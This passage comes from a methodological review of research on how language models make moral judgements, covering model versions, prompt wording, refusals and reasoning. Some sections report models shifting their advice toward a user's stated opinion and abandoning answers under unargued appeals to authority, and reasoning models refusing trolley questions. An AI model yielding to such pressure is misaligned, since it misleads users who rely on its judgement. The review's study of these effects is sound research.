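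A program that tossed a coin for every scenario would have all nine effects near 0. Its distance from people would be about 1.1 or 1.2, based on the human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report for eight of the attributes. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, were therefore no closer to people than random answers would be. They had strong preferences, but some were the opposite of people's.

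The distance from people doesn't measure agreement between versions either, because two models that are each 0.9 from people can be anywhere from 0 to 1.8 apart. On the choice between passengers and pedestrians, Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 was 0.8 below the human effect and Flash 002 was 0.6 above it. The update reversed the model's preference, but it looks like a small improvement when measured against people.

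Updates can also change the strength of a judgement without changing its direction. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024), ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 each completed a standard questionnaire 50 times. In one part, they rated 12 arguments for and against workers who had acted against their company. Both versions generally preferred the arguments against the workers, but their ratings differed significantly on eight of the 12. One argument against the workers received an average rating of −0.58 from the older version and 2.26 from the newer one.

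### What changes with a new version

A new version may differ from the old one in size, training data, post-training and default settings, so a changed judgement doesn't reveal its own cause. Size is the easiest of these to separate, because Meta and Google publish some models in several sizes. The figures that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, show how version and size interact:

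| Version | Distance from people, 8 billion | Distance from people, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | 0.8 |

The smaller and larger Llama 3 models were almost equally far from people in their moral preferences. The update to Llama 3.1 doubled the smaller model's distance and left the larger one's unchanged, so a researcher who tested only one size would have misjudged the update's effect on the other.

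The larger models' stable distance doesn't prove that their preferences stayed the same, but bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found relatively small differences between the three versions' judgements. A small informal experiment used answer probabilities to compare the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The models rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as one saying that it is acceptable to harm one person if it helps many. Both mostly scored between 2 and 3, while people tend to score near the neutral 4, and Llama 3.3 was more confident. This also suggests that the update had little effect on whether the models agreed or disagreed.

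Across all the open models in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's Moral Machine study, larger ones were generally closer to people's judgments, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Kirgis, however, found that larger and more capable models were further from people's judgments. The Moral Machine study included models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, some of which were about as far from people as random answers, so part of the improvement with size may only show that larger models can do the task. Kirgis lists no model with a stated size below 17 billion. The tasks also differ, and a model can agree with people that a car should hit one person instead of five but disagree with them about an employee's disloyal joke.

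The effect of post-training is harder to isolate because researchers would need two models that shared the same text prediction stage but received different post-training. Commercial developers rarely provide such pairs, and Almeida and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's data and architecture. The reversal in Claude Haiku's preference could have come from new post-training, new data or a change in the model's design.

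Default settings can make a model appear to change even when it hasn't. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto used each model's defaults, including temperature. Suppose a model gives saving the pedestrians a probability of 0.8 in every scenario. At a temperature of 1, it saves them 80% of the time and the effect is 0.6, but at a temperature of 0, it always saves them and the effect is 1.0. A new default temperature could therefore make a preference look stronger or weaker, but it couldn't plausibly turn −0.7 into +0.7, so Gemini 1.5 Flash must have changed in some other way. A default that turns reasoning on is a bigger problem, because reasoning could change a judgement's direction as well as its strength.

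### Why dated snapshots matter

Developers often release several snapshots, or fixed copies, of a model under one general name. Researchers can request a snapshot by its date or number. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 is a snapshot of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. The general name usually refers to the snapshot the developer currently recommends, so researchers who use it can get a different model without changing their software.

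GPT-3.5's answers to the Moral Machine scenarios changed considerably between snapshots. The March 2023 snapshot strongly favoured people who were obeying the law, with an effect of 0.7, while later ones were almost neutral. The preference for humans over pets also weakened, from 0.7 in early snapshots to 0.2 in later ones. Two researchers who tested "GPT-3.5" a few months apart could therefore have correctly reported contradictory results.

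Jotautaitė and colleagues refer to "Gemini-1.5-Flash" without a snapshot number, although the snapshots of that model had opposite preferences about passengers and pedestrians. Kirgis likewise lists "GPT-4o" and "Gemini-1.5-Pro" without dates. If someone repeats either experiment with models of the same names and gets different answers, they can't tell from the names whether the model changed or the original result was unreliable. Researchers can avoid this by recording the exact snapshot, the date and all the settings. They should also ask the old and new snapshots the same questions at the same time, before developers withdraw the old ones.

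## How much do wording, answer format and conversation change the judgement?

Recording the snapshot identifies the exact version of the model, but its answer still depends on the text it receives, including any earlier conversation, the wording of the scenario and the instructions for answering. If changing this text shifts a judgement as much as switching to another developer's model does, a comparison that used a single prompt can't show how much the models themselves differ.

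### The user's profession

Fourie and colleagues tested whether wrongness ratings depend on who seems to be asking. The user sent six messages in each conversation. The first mentioned a profession, such as judge, teacher, debt collector or casino pit boss, and the next three discussed that work without expressing a moral view or mentioning any of the acts. The fifth asked for a quick rating of one act, from 0 to 100. The sixth asked what the model took the user's role to be and whether that role had affected the rating.

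GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each had 6,000 conversations at a temperature of 1, 30 for each combination of 20 professions and ten acts. Each conversation covered only one act, so the rating of one act couldn't influence the rating of another.

The profession affected the ratings of all ten acts in both models. For depriving someone of pleasure, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating was 36.8 points higher with the harshest profession than with the most lenient one, and for breaking the law the gap was 36.2 points. Gemini's widest gap was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. These figures compare the highest of 20 averages with the lowest, so they exaggerate the typical effect, and random variation adds to them. If the 30 repeats had a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would put the highest and lowest averages about seven points apart, far less than the gaps in the study.

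The ratings often suited the profession. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating highest with a casino pit boss, while Gemini rated it highest with a corporate executive and second highest with the pit boss. Ratings for breaking the law tended to be above average with debt collectors and repossession agents, and well below average with community organisers. Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5, which left little room for such effects.

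With some professions, including judge, debt collector and pit boss, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing. It rated each act separately. Asking which is morally worse, as Wasson and colleagues do, might well give the opposite result.

"Breaking the law" also doesn't specify an offence. After a conversation with a repossession agent, the model may be rating something like breaking into a garage to seize a car, and after one with a community organiser, something like blocking a road in protest. Its ratings would then differ because the acts differ, even if its standards stayed the same. Researchers could check this by naming the offence, for example shoplifting a coat.

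### How much of the variation comes from the profession?

Fourie and colleagues measured the overall effect with eta squared, the share of the variation in an act's ratings that lies between professions:

η² = SS(between) / (SS(between) + SS(within))

SS(between) takes the squared difference between each profession's average and the overall average, and counts it once for every rating of that profession. SS(within) is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and its own profession's average. Suppose a model rates a judge 78, 80 and 82 and a teacher 68, 70 and 72. The two averages, 80 and 70, are each 5 points from the overall average of 75, so SS(between) is 6 × 5² = 150. Four of the ratings are 2 points from their profession's average and the other two equal it, so SS(within) is 4 × 2² = 16. Eta squared is 150 / (150 + 16), or 0.90.

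In the study, the share of variance in ratings explained by profession (eta squared) ranged from 0.106 to 0.727. By convention, 0.14 or more counts as a large effect. With 20 professions and 600 ratings, chance alone would produce about 0.03.

| Act | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | 0.727 | 0.613 |
| Breaking the law | 0.623 | 0.312 |
| Depriving of pleasure | 0.536 | 0.337 |
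| Cheating | 0.441 | 0.435 |
| Killing | 0.368 | 0.106 |
| Causing pain | 0.196 | 0.346 |

Eta squared can be high even when the ratings move only slightly. If every distance in the example were a tenth as large, with averages of 99.5 and 98.5, eta squared would still be 0.90. GPT-4.1 mini's value for killing can therefore be large even though its ratings were mostly near the top of the scale. The gaps in points are a better guide to whether the profession matters in practice.

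The study has no condition without a profession, because in pilot tests the models assumed the user had one even after a generic conversation. It therefore shows that ratings differ between professions, but not how far any profession moves a model from its usual rating. When Fourie and colleagues describe the judge as often more lenient than average, they mean the average of these 20 professions. Asking the question with no conversation before it would give a reference point, but any difference could come from removing either the profession or the four messages.

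The researchers also seem to have used only one script per profession. They repeated it 30 times, but that doesn't test whether another script for the same profession might have produced different ratings. Wording alone probably doesn't explain the results, though, since both models rated cheating harshly when the user ran a casino floor.

The profession can also change how much the two models agree. When the profession was judge, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law near the top of the scale, while Gemini's ratings were much lower and more variable. A researcher who used only that script would find a wide gap between OpenAI's model and Google's, but might find a smaller one with another script.

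### Refused and hedged answers

Besides the 44 hedged replies, the two models gave 58 outright refusals. After Fourie and colleagues recovered what ratings they could from the hedged replies, 66 were still missing. No ratings were missing for killing, and 58 of the missing ratings were for breaking the law.

Ratings recovered from hedged replies were lower than those from plain replies for the same act and profession, so leaving out the hedged replies would have made the models look harsher. For example, if 24 plain replies averaged 80 and six hedged ones averaged 50, leaving out the hedged replies would raise the overall average from 74 to 80.

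Refusals contain no rating, but researchers can calculate how far they could shift an average. If 20 replies give ratings that average 60 and another ten are refusals, the full average could be anywhere from 40, if all the missing ratings were 0, to 73, if they were all 100. Gemini had 44 missing ratings out of 600 for breaking the law, which leaves its average uncertain by up to 7.3 points. The uncertainty is greater for the judge, where Gemini refused more often.

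Some studies use the prompt to prevent refusals. *OMIT the Action* (2026) includes one prompt that requires exactly "yes" or "no" and doesn't allow the model to refuse, abstain or hedge. Every model then has an answer to every question, but readers can't tell forced answers from confident ones. It would be better to let models decline at first, press only the ones that do, and report both results.

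### Rewriting the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the scenario instead of the user. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 Reddit posts in 11 ways and collected 129,156 verdicts on the new versions from the same four models as before. A verdict counts as flipped if it differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all of them preserved the central conflict.

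| Type of change | Example | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Adding a sentence about unusually warm weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | Adding that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 24.3% |

The researchers attribute the surface flips largely to random variation, because 8.3% of the models' verdicts on the original posts weren't the same in all three runs. That figure is too high for a fair comparison because it counts a disagreement between any of the three runs. When the runs disagree, usually one differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. Two single runs would therefore disagree about two thirds as often, or 5.5% of the time.

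On this basis, random variation would flip about 2.6% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but surface edits flipped 7.3%. For Claude, the figures are 4.1% and 7.1%. For DeepSeek, they are 8.9% and 8.2%, so random variation alone could explain its flips. Surface edits do seem to change some verdicts from GPT-4.1 and Claude, the steadier models, even though the models in Madur's study rarely changed a two-way verdict after rewording.

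The point-of-view result probably has more than one cause. The posts were already in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept it. That rewrite removed the references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person rewrite flipped 27.3%. The printed prompts also replace the forum's slang abbreviations with plain labels for who is at fault, so much of the effect may come from the missing slang or the new labels.

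Persuasion cues add information, so some of those changes may be reasonable. If everyone the narrator talked to disapproves, that is weak evidence that the narrator did wrong, and such claims raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding a self-defence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also raised that share, by 1.9 points. In the quarrel over caffeinated tea, it led three of the four models to switch from blaming no one to blaming the narrator.

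Flip rates ranged from 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person to 54.0% for those that blamed no one. The order of the verdicts is more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper also gives 30.2% for the no-blame verdicts, and its rates for the four verdicts are too high to average to the overall rate of 12.4%.

After the rewrites, agreement between the models rose by only 0.6 percentage points on average. A rewrite can make two models start agreeing on one post and stop agreeing on another, which leaves the total almost the same. A stable agreement score is therefore no evidence that the models' verdicts are stable.

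### Explanation before verdict

In the usual format, the models gave the verdict before the explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had the models explain first, which turns the explanation into a short chain of thought.

They compared this format with two others. One moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up a model's task before the user writes anything. The other gave the model only the post, with no instructions. The table shows how many verdicts on 100 original posts differed from those in the usual format:

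| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Reasoning may not be why 22.8% of verdicts flipped, because moving the instructions flipped almost as many, and that format still put the verdict first. The format with moved instructions also had shorter definitions of the labels, so small differences in the instructions may be enough to change a verdict. The paper doesn't report a rerun of the usual format on the same 100 posts, so we can't tell how many of the 22.8% would have flipped anyway. With 100 posts per model, each percentage is also uncertain by up to about 9 points in either direction.

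About 91 of the 400 verdicts flipped when the explanation came first, but the number that blamed exactly one side fell only from 284 to 269. An average over all the posts would have hidden most of these changes.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the answer format matters more than how the story is told. Their comparison isn't fair to the story. For the format tests, they chose posts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common, whereas in the full set more than half of all verdicts blamed only the other person, which is the most stable verdict. A sample with more unstable verdicts would produce more flips whatever the researchers changed.

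Turning reasoning on only slightly increased how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats with instructions, from 67.8% of posts to 69.2%. The figure was 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 61.3% for R1, its reasoning version. A chain of thought comes before both the explanation and the verdict, so it should make their order matter less. Because the differences were so small, the lack of a chain of thought is unlikely to be the main reason why the format matters.

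Without instructions, the models mostly gave advice, and another model sorted their replies into verdicts. The sorting was unreliable, matching one human annotator on 48% of a test sample and another on 56%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 68%. Some of the 55% in the table must come from sorting errors.

Even so, models seem to blame the user much less often when they aren't asked for a verdict. Verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies counted as having no verdict, compared with 2% or less in the two other alternative formats. The 21% is probably too high, because the sorting model assigned "no verdict" about twice as often as the annotators did. Still, the number of missing answers depends on the format as well as on the model and the scenario.

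### Longer conversations

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger models in conversations of two to five turns. The models had reasoning turned on, so the results show which influences persist despite reasoning and don't measure immediate judgements.

The study used 200 dilemmas, such as whether to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops for a charity event. A simulated user gave one argument for the action and one against, in either order, in one message or two. In some conversations the user also stated a view at the start, remarked on something irrelevant such as the weather, or added a relevant new fact. These combinations produced 48,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each model's free-text advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), and its scores exactly matched human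 ratings in 86% of a checked sample.

| Did the model's advice stay the same on average when the user... | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made an irrelevant remark? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| stated a view? | No | No | No | Yes |
| reversed the order of the arguments, sent separately? | No | No | No | No |
| split the arguments over two messages? | No | No | No | No |

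The irrelevant remarks moved average scores by less than 0.03 points. Relevant new facts, which should change the advice, moved the scores of all four models, by up to 0.66 points. Claude's scores moved least, and in dilemmas about AI agents, new facts in favour of acting moved its score by only 0.15 points.

When the user stated a view, the GPT and Gemini models shifted towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Individual cases moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude showed no significant shift. A stated opinion can therefore create or remove a disagreement between Claude and the other models.

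When the arguments came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. When both came in one message, the order made no significant difference on average. Reversing the order changed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the arguments over two messages changed it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so some of the recommendations might also have changed if the same conversation had been repeated. But random variation wouldn't consistently favour the later argument.

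*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) used 972,000 responses from nine models to test whether models yield more to users' good suggestions than to their bad ones. On factual questions, the models followed helpful hints more than harmful ones. On moral questions, they followed both almost equally, and more capable models were no more selective.

### How a shared prompt distorts agreement

Giving all models the same prompt, as researchers usually do to keep the comparison fair, can make the models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models compare 100 pairs of acts, and each favours neither act in the same 40 pairs. If both models pick the first option in those pairs, their answers will match on all 40, whereas random choices would match on only about 20.

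Wasson and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders. This alone doesn't remove the false agreement, because the two models pick the first option in both orders and still match on all 40 pairs. Researchers have to combine each model's two answers to a pair before comparing models. A model that answers "1" in both orders has chosen each act once, which counts as no preference.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options changed a model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. After further training, this fell to 6.6%, but the model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). A model that gives the same verdict when the options are reversed can therefore still be influenced in other ways.

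Models can also favour a particular word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice and then reversed the question. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "no" to both. That task wasn't moral, but the same habit would distort a moral survey. Two models with this habit would agree that an act is wrong when asked whether it is permissible, and agree that it isn't wrong when asked whether it is wrong.

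When only one model favours an option because of its position, this creates false disagreement with the other models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the order of the options made little difference to most models, but GPT-5 mini leaned towards the last option by 23.3 percentage points in a yes-or-no format and towards the first in a different format.

Rating scales also create false disagreement. Fourie and colleagues described only the two ends of their scale, so one model may rate a moderately wrong act 50 and another may rate it 70. Kirgis labelled all five points, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) labelled all seven points of its acceptability scale so that models would interpret it consistently. Labels help, but two models can still draw the line between "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong" in different places.

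If one model rates everything from a rude remark to theft 20 points higher than another does, it may be stricter, or it may just use the scale differently. In Fourie and colleagues' data, Gemini rated depriving someone of pleasure as more wrong than GPT-4.1 mini did for every profession. But when the profession was judge, Gemini rated breaking the law as much less wrong than GPT-4.1 mini did. A constant difference in how the models use the scale can't produce both results.

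### A minimum design

Repeating one question many times gives a precise answer to that question, but a slightly different wording may give another. Suppose a model's ratings of an act have a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings and 4 points between repeats of the same wording. With w wordings and r repeats of each, the standard error of the average is:

√(8²/w + 4²/(w × r))

With 30 questions, asking one wording 30 times gives an error of 8.0 points, while asking ten wordings three times each gives an error of 2.6 points. Extra repeats can't reduce the error from the wording, so researchers should use most of their questions to try new wordings.

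Tests should reword the question as well as the story. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) swaps one word, "approve" for "oppose", and combines this with changes to the answer labels and their order, making eight versions of each question. A study that tests the influence of a particular sentence should reword that sentence too. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses ten wordings of a user's preference about whom to save and finds that most effects keep the same direction.

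A minimum design for comparing immediate judgements could look like this:

1. Write four wordings of each scenario and question, and have people check that the facts stay the same.
2. Present each wording with the options in both orders. For ratings, reverse the scale instead, so that 100 means "not wrong at all", and convert the answers back.
3. Ask each version three times, in a new conversation that contains nothing about the user, with the answer before any explanation.
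4. Combine each model's answers across wordings and orders before comparing it with other models.
5. Report how often each model agrees with itself across wordings, next to how often it agrees with the others.
6. Report refusals and hedged answers for every model and scenario, and calculate agreement both with refusals left out and with refusal as an answer of its own.

This takes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 questions per scenario for each model, so five models and 100 scenarios would need 12,000 questions. Fourie and colleagues ran the same number of conversations, each six messages long.

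The fifth step provides a reference point for the agreement score. If two models agree on 80% of scenarios and each gives the same judgement across wordings on 98%, the models differ in their judgements. If each does so on only 80%, wording alone could account for the disagreement.

The sixth step matters most for contestable acts. Suppose two models refuse to judge the same 10 of 100 scenarios and agree on 72 of the other 90. Their agreement is 80% if refusals are excluded and 82% if refusal counts as an answer. If each model instead refuses a different 10 and they agree on 64 of the remaining 80, agreement is still 80% if refusals are excluded but only 64% if refusal counts as an answer.

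## In which direction does reasoning move a judgement?

A model's judgement without reasoning predicts its judgement after reasoning if reasoning rarely changes the answer or always shifts it in the same direction. Reasoning changed only 1 to 9% of the verdicts that Madur's five models gave on short scenarios. Studies of ratings, choices and answers given under pressure found larger changes, and their direction varied.

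### Responsibility ratings

In the main scenarios that Hosseini and colleagues gave 12 models, two patients need a kidney transplant. Patient A has no harmful habit. Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, and has either stopped or continued since the diagnosis. The kidney goes to A because of B's habit. The models rated B's responsibility for three things from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"), as participants in an earlier study had done.

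| B is responsible for... | People | 11 models, reasoning off | 8 models, reasoning on | Average change in the 7 models tested both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.41 | +0.11 |
| the organ failure | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.91 | +0.36 |
| missing out on the kidney | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.55 | +0.56 |

The last column is the best guide to the effect of reasoning, because the two columns before it cover different groups of models. The researchers ran four models only without reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro only with it. For the habit, the average rating is slightly lower in the group with reasoning on than in the group with it off, but the seven models tested both ways gave slightly higher ratings on average after reasoning.

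Five of the seven models gave higher ratings overall with reasoning on. Averaged over the three questions, the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each rose by more than 0.7 points, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed. Opus's immediate ratings are therefore a good guide to its reasoned ones, but those of Haiku, from the same developer, are much lower than its reasoned ones. Flash-Lite's result is harder to interpret because its "minimal" setting may not have turned reasoning off completely.

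The increase is most consistent for missing out on the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues used a test that compares each model with itself, and got a p-value of 0.016. With seven models, that is the lowest value the test can give:

2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016

It occurs only when all seven models change in the same direction, so even Opus and Flash-Lite must have given slightly higher ratings on this question. The evidence for the organ failure is weaker, with a p-value of 0.047 in one of three tests. Ratings for the habit had little room to rise because they were already near the top of the scale.

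### More responsible, but treated no worse

In a second set of scenarios, B has stopped the habit, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as A. The models could give the kidney to either patient or leave the choice to chance. People chose A, the less culpable patient, 67.6% of the time. Models chose A in 24.7% of their answers with reasoning off and 9.4% with reasoning on. Most of the other answers left the choice to chance.

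Much of the gap between 24.7% and 9.4% arises because the two averages cover different models. Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers tested only without reasoning, almost always chose A, which adds about nine points to the average without reasoning. Among the seven models tested both ways, reasoning raised the share of random choices only from 81.5% to 88.0%. Two models account for most of this increase. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of A answers fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time, with or without reasoning.

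Reasoning therefore brought the models' ratings closer to people's but moved their choices slightly further away. Whether reasoning seems to make models judge more like people can depend on which of the two is measured.

Hosseini and colleagues think that the models have a stable commitment to treating patients equally, which reasoning strengthens. To test this, they examined the written reasoning of five models. In 279 answers, a model rated B as highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness as the reason to set it aside. This is evidence that the models didn't simply overlook B's responsibility. But the researchers classified the texts by keywords, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness or equal treatment.

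The preference for a random choice also depends on how the researchers ask the question. Across all the models and settings, it fell from 83% to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation, without the earlier scenarios and answers. In a test with five models, it fell from 79% to 59% when the third option was "decline to choose" instead of "decide randomly". Both changes are about three times as large as the effect of turning reasoning on, so calling the preference "stable" seems too strong.

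A responsibility rating doesn't measure wrongness. Someone can believe that smokers are fully responsible for smoking and that smoking isn't immoral. "Responsible" can also just mean "the cause", as in "the storm was responsible for the power cut". In that sense, B's habit is responsible for the decision to give A the kidney, whether or not the decision was fair.

The models answered questions about responsibility and blame differently. When asked whether missing out on the kidney was B's own fault, the models averaged 2.90 on a seven-point scale, close to "somewhat disagree", while people averaged 4.84, close to "somewhat agree". A half-point increase in responsibility ratings therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models condemn an act more strongly. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same models how wrong it was for B to keep smoking, with reasoning off and on.

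### The footbridge case

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. They had compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-mini. Himmelreich repeated their experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini.

The original lever question assumes that the model knows the trolley problem and, without describing the case, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requests a yes or no. GPT-4o answered "yes" in 30% of 1,000 replies and o3-mini in all of them, but this gap doesn't establish a large effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o's low figure came largely from refusals and evasive replies to that wording. GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training, answered "yes" to the same question 99% of the time. When the prompt described the case in full, all four models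 answered "yes" at least 94% of the time.

For the footbridge, the models continued to differ. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" to pushing the stranger, in 100 replies per wording:

| Model | Original wording | "No" listed before "yes" | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
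| o3-mini | 2% (86% refused) | 2% (52% refused) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55% refused) | 6% (28% refused) | 43% (30% refused) | 9% (3% refused) |

GPT-4o rejected pushing in at least 97% of its replies to each wording. The reasoning models endorsed it 43% and 71% of the time when the prompt described the case. On the original wording, they mostly refused to answer, and when they did answer, they chose "no" more often than "yes".

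Changing the order of the options affected whether the reasoning models answered at all. When "no" came first, o3's "no" answers rose from 40% to 66% and o3-mini's from 12% to 46%, while their refusals fell by similar amounts. Their "yes" answers hardly changed. If refusals were left out, o3-mini's share of "yes" answers would appear to fall from 14% to 4%, although it gave two "yes" answers in 100 in both orders.

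o3's answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. It said that the user should push the stranger in 43% of its replies when the prompt described the case, but called pushing morally permissible in only 9% when the prompt just named it. If someone should do something, it must be permissible to do it. Reasoning evidently didn't protect o3 from the effects of wording.

### Why different models can't isolate reasoning

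Reasoning may not explain the gap between GPT-4o's 0% and o3-mini's 71%, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their post-training.

In Himmelreich's results for the wording about permissibility, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differ by 92 points, although neither is a reasoning model, and o3 and o3-mini differ by 44 points, although both are. A gap of 43 or 71 points between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model could therefore have a cause other than reasoning.

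GPT-4o mini's 92% may reflect a tendency to say "yes" rather than a moral judgement. In the lever case, it always answered "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?", but when asked whether the user should not pull it, it chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91% of the time. Any such tendency has limits, since it almost always answered "no" to the other footbridge wordings.

Researchers should collect answers with and without reasoning at the same time, even when both sets come from the same model. When Himmelreich put the original lever question to the same GPT-4o snapshot again nine days later, "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but couldn't confirm it. If reasoning had been off in the first run and on in the second, the drop would have looked like an effect of reasoning.

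### The language of reasoning

The effect of reasoning can depend on the language the model reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. With reasoning on throughout, a model condemned the parents in English but sided with them when it both read the story and reasoned in Chinese. The change could come from how the model understands the Chinese story or from its reasoning in Chinese.

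To separate these explanations, the researchers also had models reason in Chinese about English stories and in English about Chinese ones. Nine models judged 847 Reddit posts and 1,048 scenarios adapted from a Chinese benchmark in all four combinations. The researchers then calculated how often each model judged that the narrator was in the wrong. These are the results on the Reddit posts for Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu:

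| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the language of Ernie's reasoning moved its rate by 21.2 points for English stories and 26.5 points for Chinese ones. Changing the language of the story moved it by less than three points.

Ernie is an extreme case. Averaged over the nine models, the language of reasoning moved the rate by 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit posts, and the language of the story moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese scenarios, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. Eight models gave similar results on the Reddit posts when Li and colleagues replaced the original translations with Google Translate's. The exact sizes are less certain, because the paper's rates for each model give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit posts, but the language of reasoning has the larger effect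 in both sets of figures.

These figures describe the overall rate, not the number of verdicts that changed. On the Reddit posts, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the language of reasoning. On the Chinese scenarios, changing the story's language reversed clearly more for four of the nine models. The two results are compatible if changing the story's language makes some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, so that the changes cancel out. For example, if 20 verdicts change, the rate stays the same when ten go each way, but falls when 15 become more lenient and five become harsher.

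Reasoning in Chinese usually made models more lenient, but the language itself may not be the cause. Chinese chains of thought were about a quarter as long as English ones, and lenient verdicts tended to follow shorter explanations. The prompt also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to imitate views associated with such speakers. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among the models that mostly followed it, the reasoning language still had 1.6 times the effect of the story's language on the Chinese scenarios.

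The relative weight that models gave to concerns such as harm, loyalty and fairness hardly changed with the language, so the main difference was in how readily they blamed the narrator. Because Li and colleagues didn't collect verdicts with reasoning off, their study can't show whether a model's immediate verdict is closer to its reasoned verdict in English or in Chinese.

### Reasoning under pressure from authority

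Chains of thought can also make a model more likely to give in to pressure. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, the researchers put a short note before a moral question with two options. The note claimed, for example, that leading experts considered one option the only correct answer, but gave no argument for it. The measure of interest is the harmful compliance rate:

harmful compliance rate = correct answers abandoned after a misleading note / answers that were correct without a note

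An answer is correct if it matches the label in ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with standard answers. If a model answers 500 questions correctly and switches its answer on 50 of them when the note recommends the other option, its rate is 10%.

With notes that appealed to authority, GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate was 10.0% when it answered immediately. The rate rose to 32.1% when the prompt asked for one or two sentences of reasoning first, although that prompt also told the model to ignore "irrelevant social noise". It was 56.0% when the reasoning had no length limit.

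Other models reacted differently. For strongly worded notes, including ones that appealed to majority opinion, brief reasoning raised the rate in six of the nine models and lowered it in three. The rate rose from 11.5% to 90.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and fell from 68.2% to 48.5% for GPT-4o mini.

"Harmful" is a doubtful label for these switches. Without a note, GPT-4o matched the ETHICS answers on only 48.6% of the moral questions, slightly below chance, so whether its first answer counted as correct was almost arbitrary. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o switched from its first answer more often with reasoning, but not that reasoning made its answers worse. When the first answer was wrong and the note recommended the correct one, brief reasoning also raised its rate of switching, from 15.3% to 31.3%.

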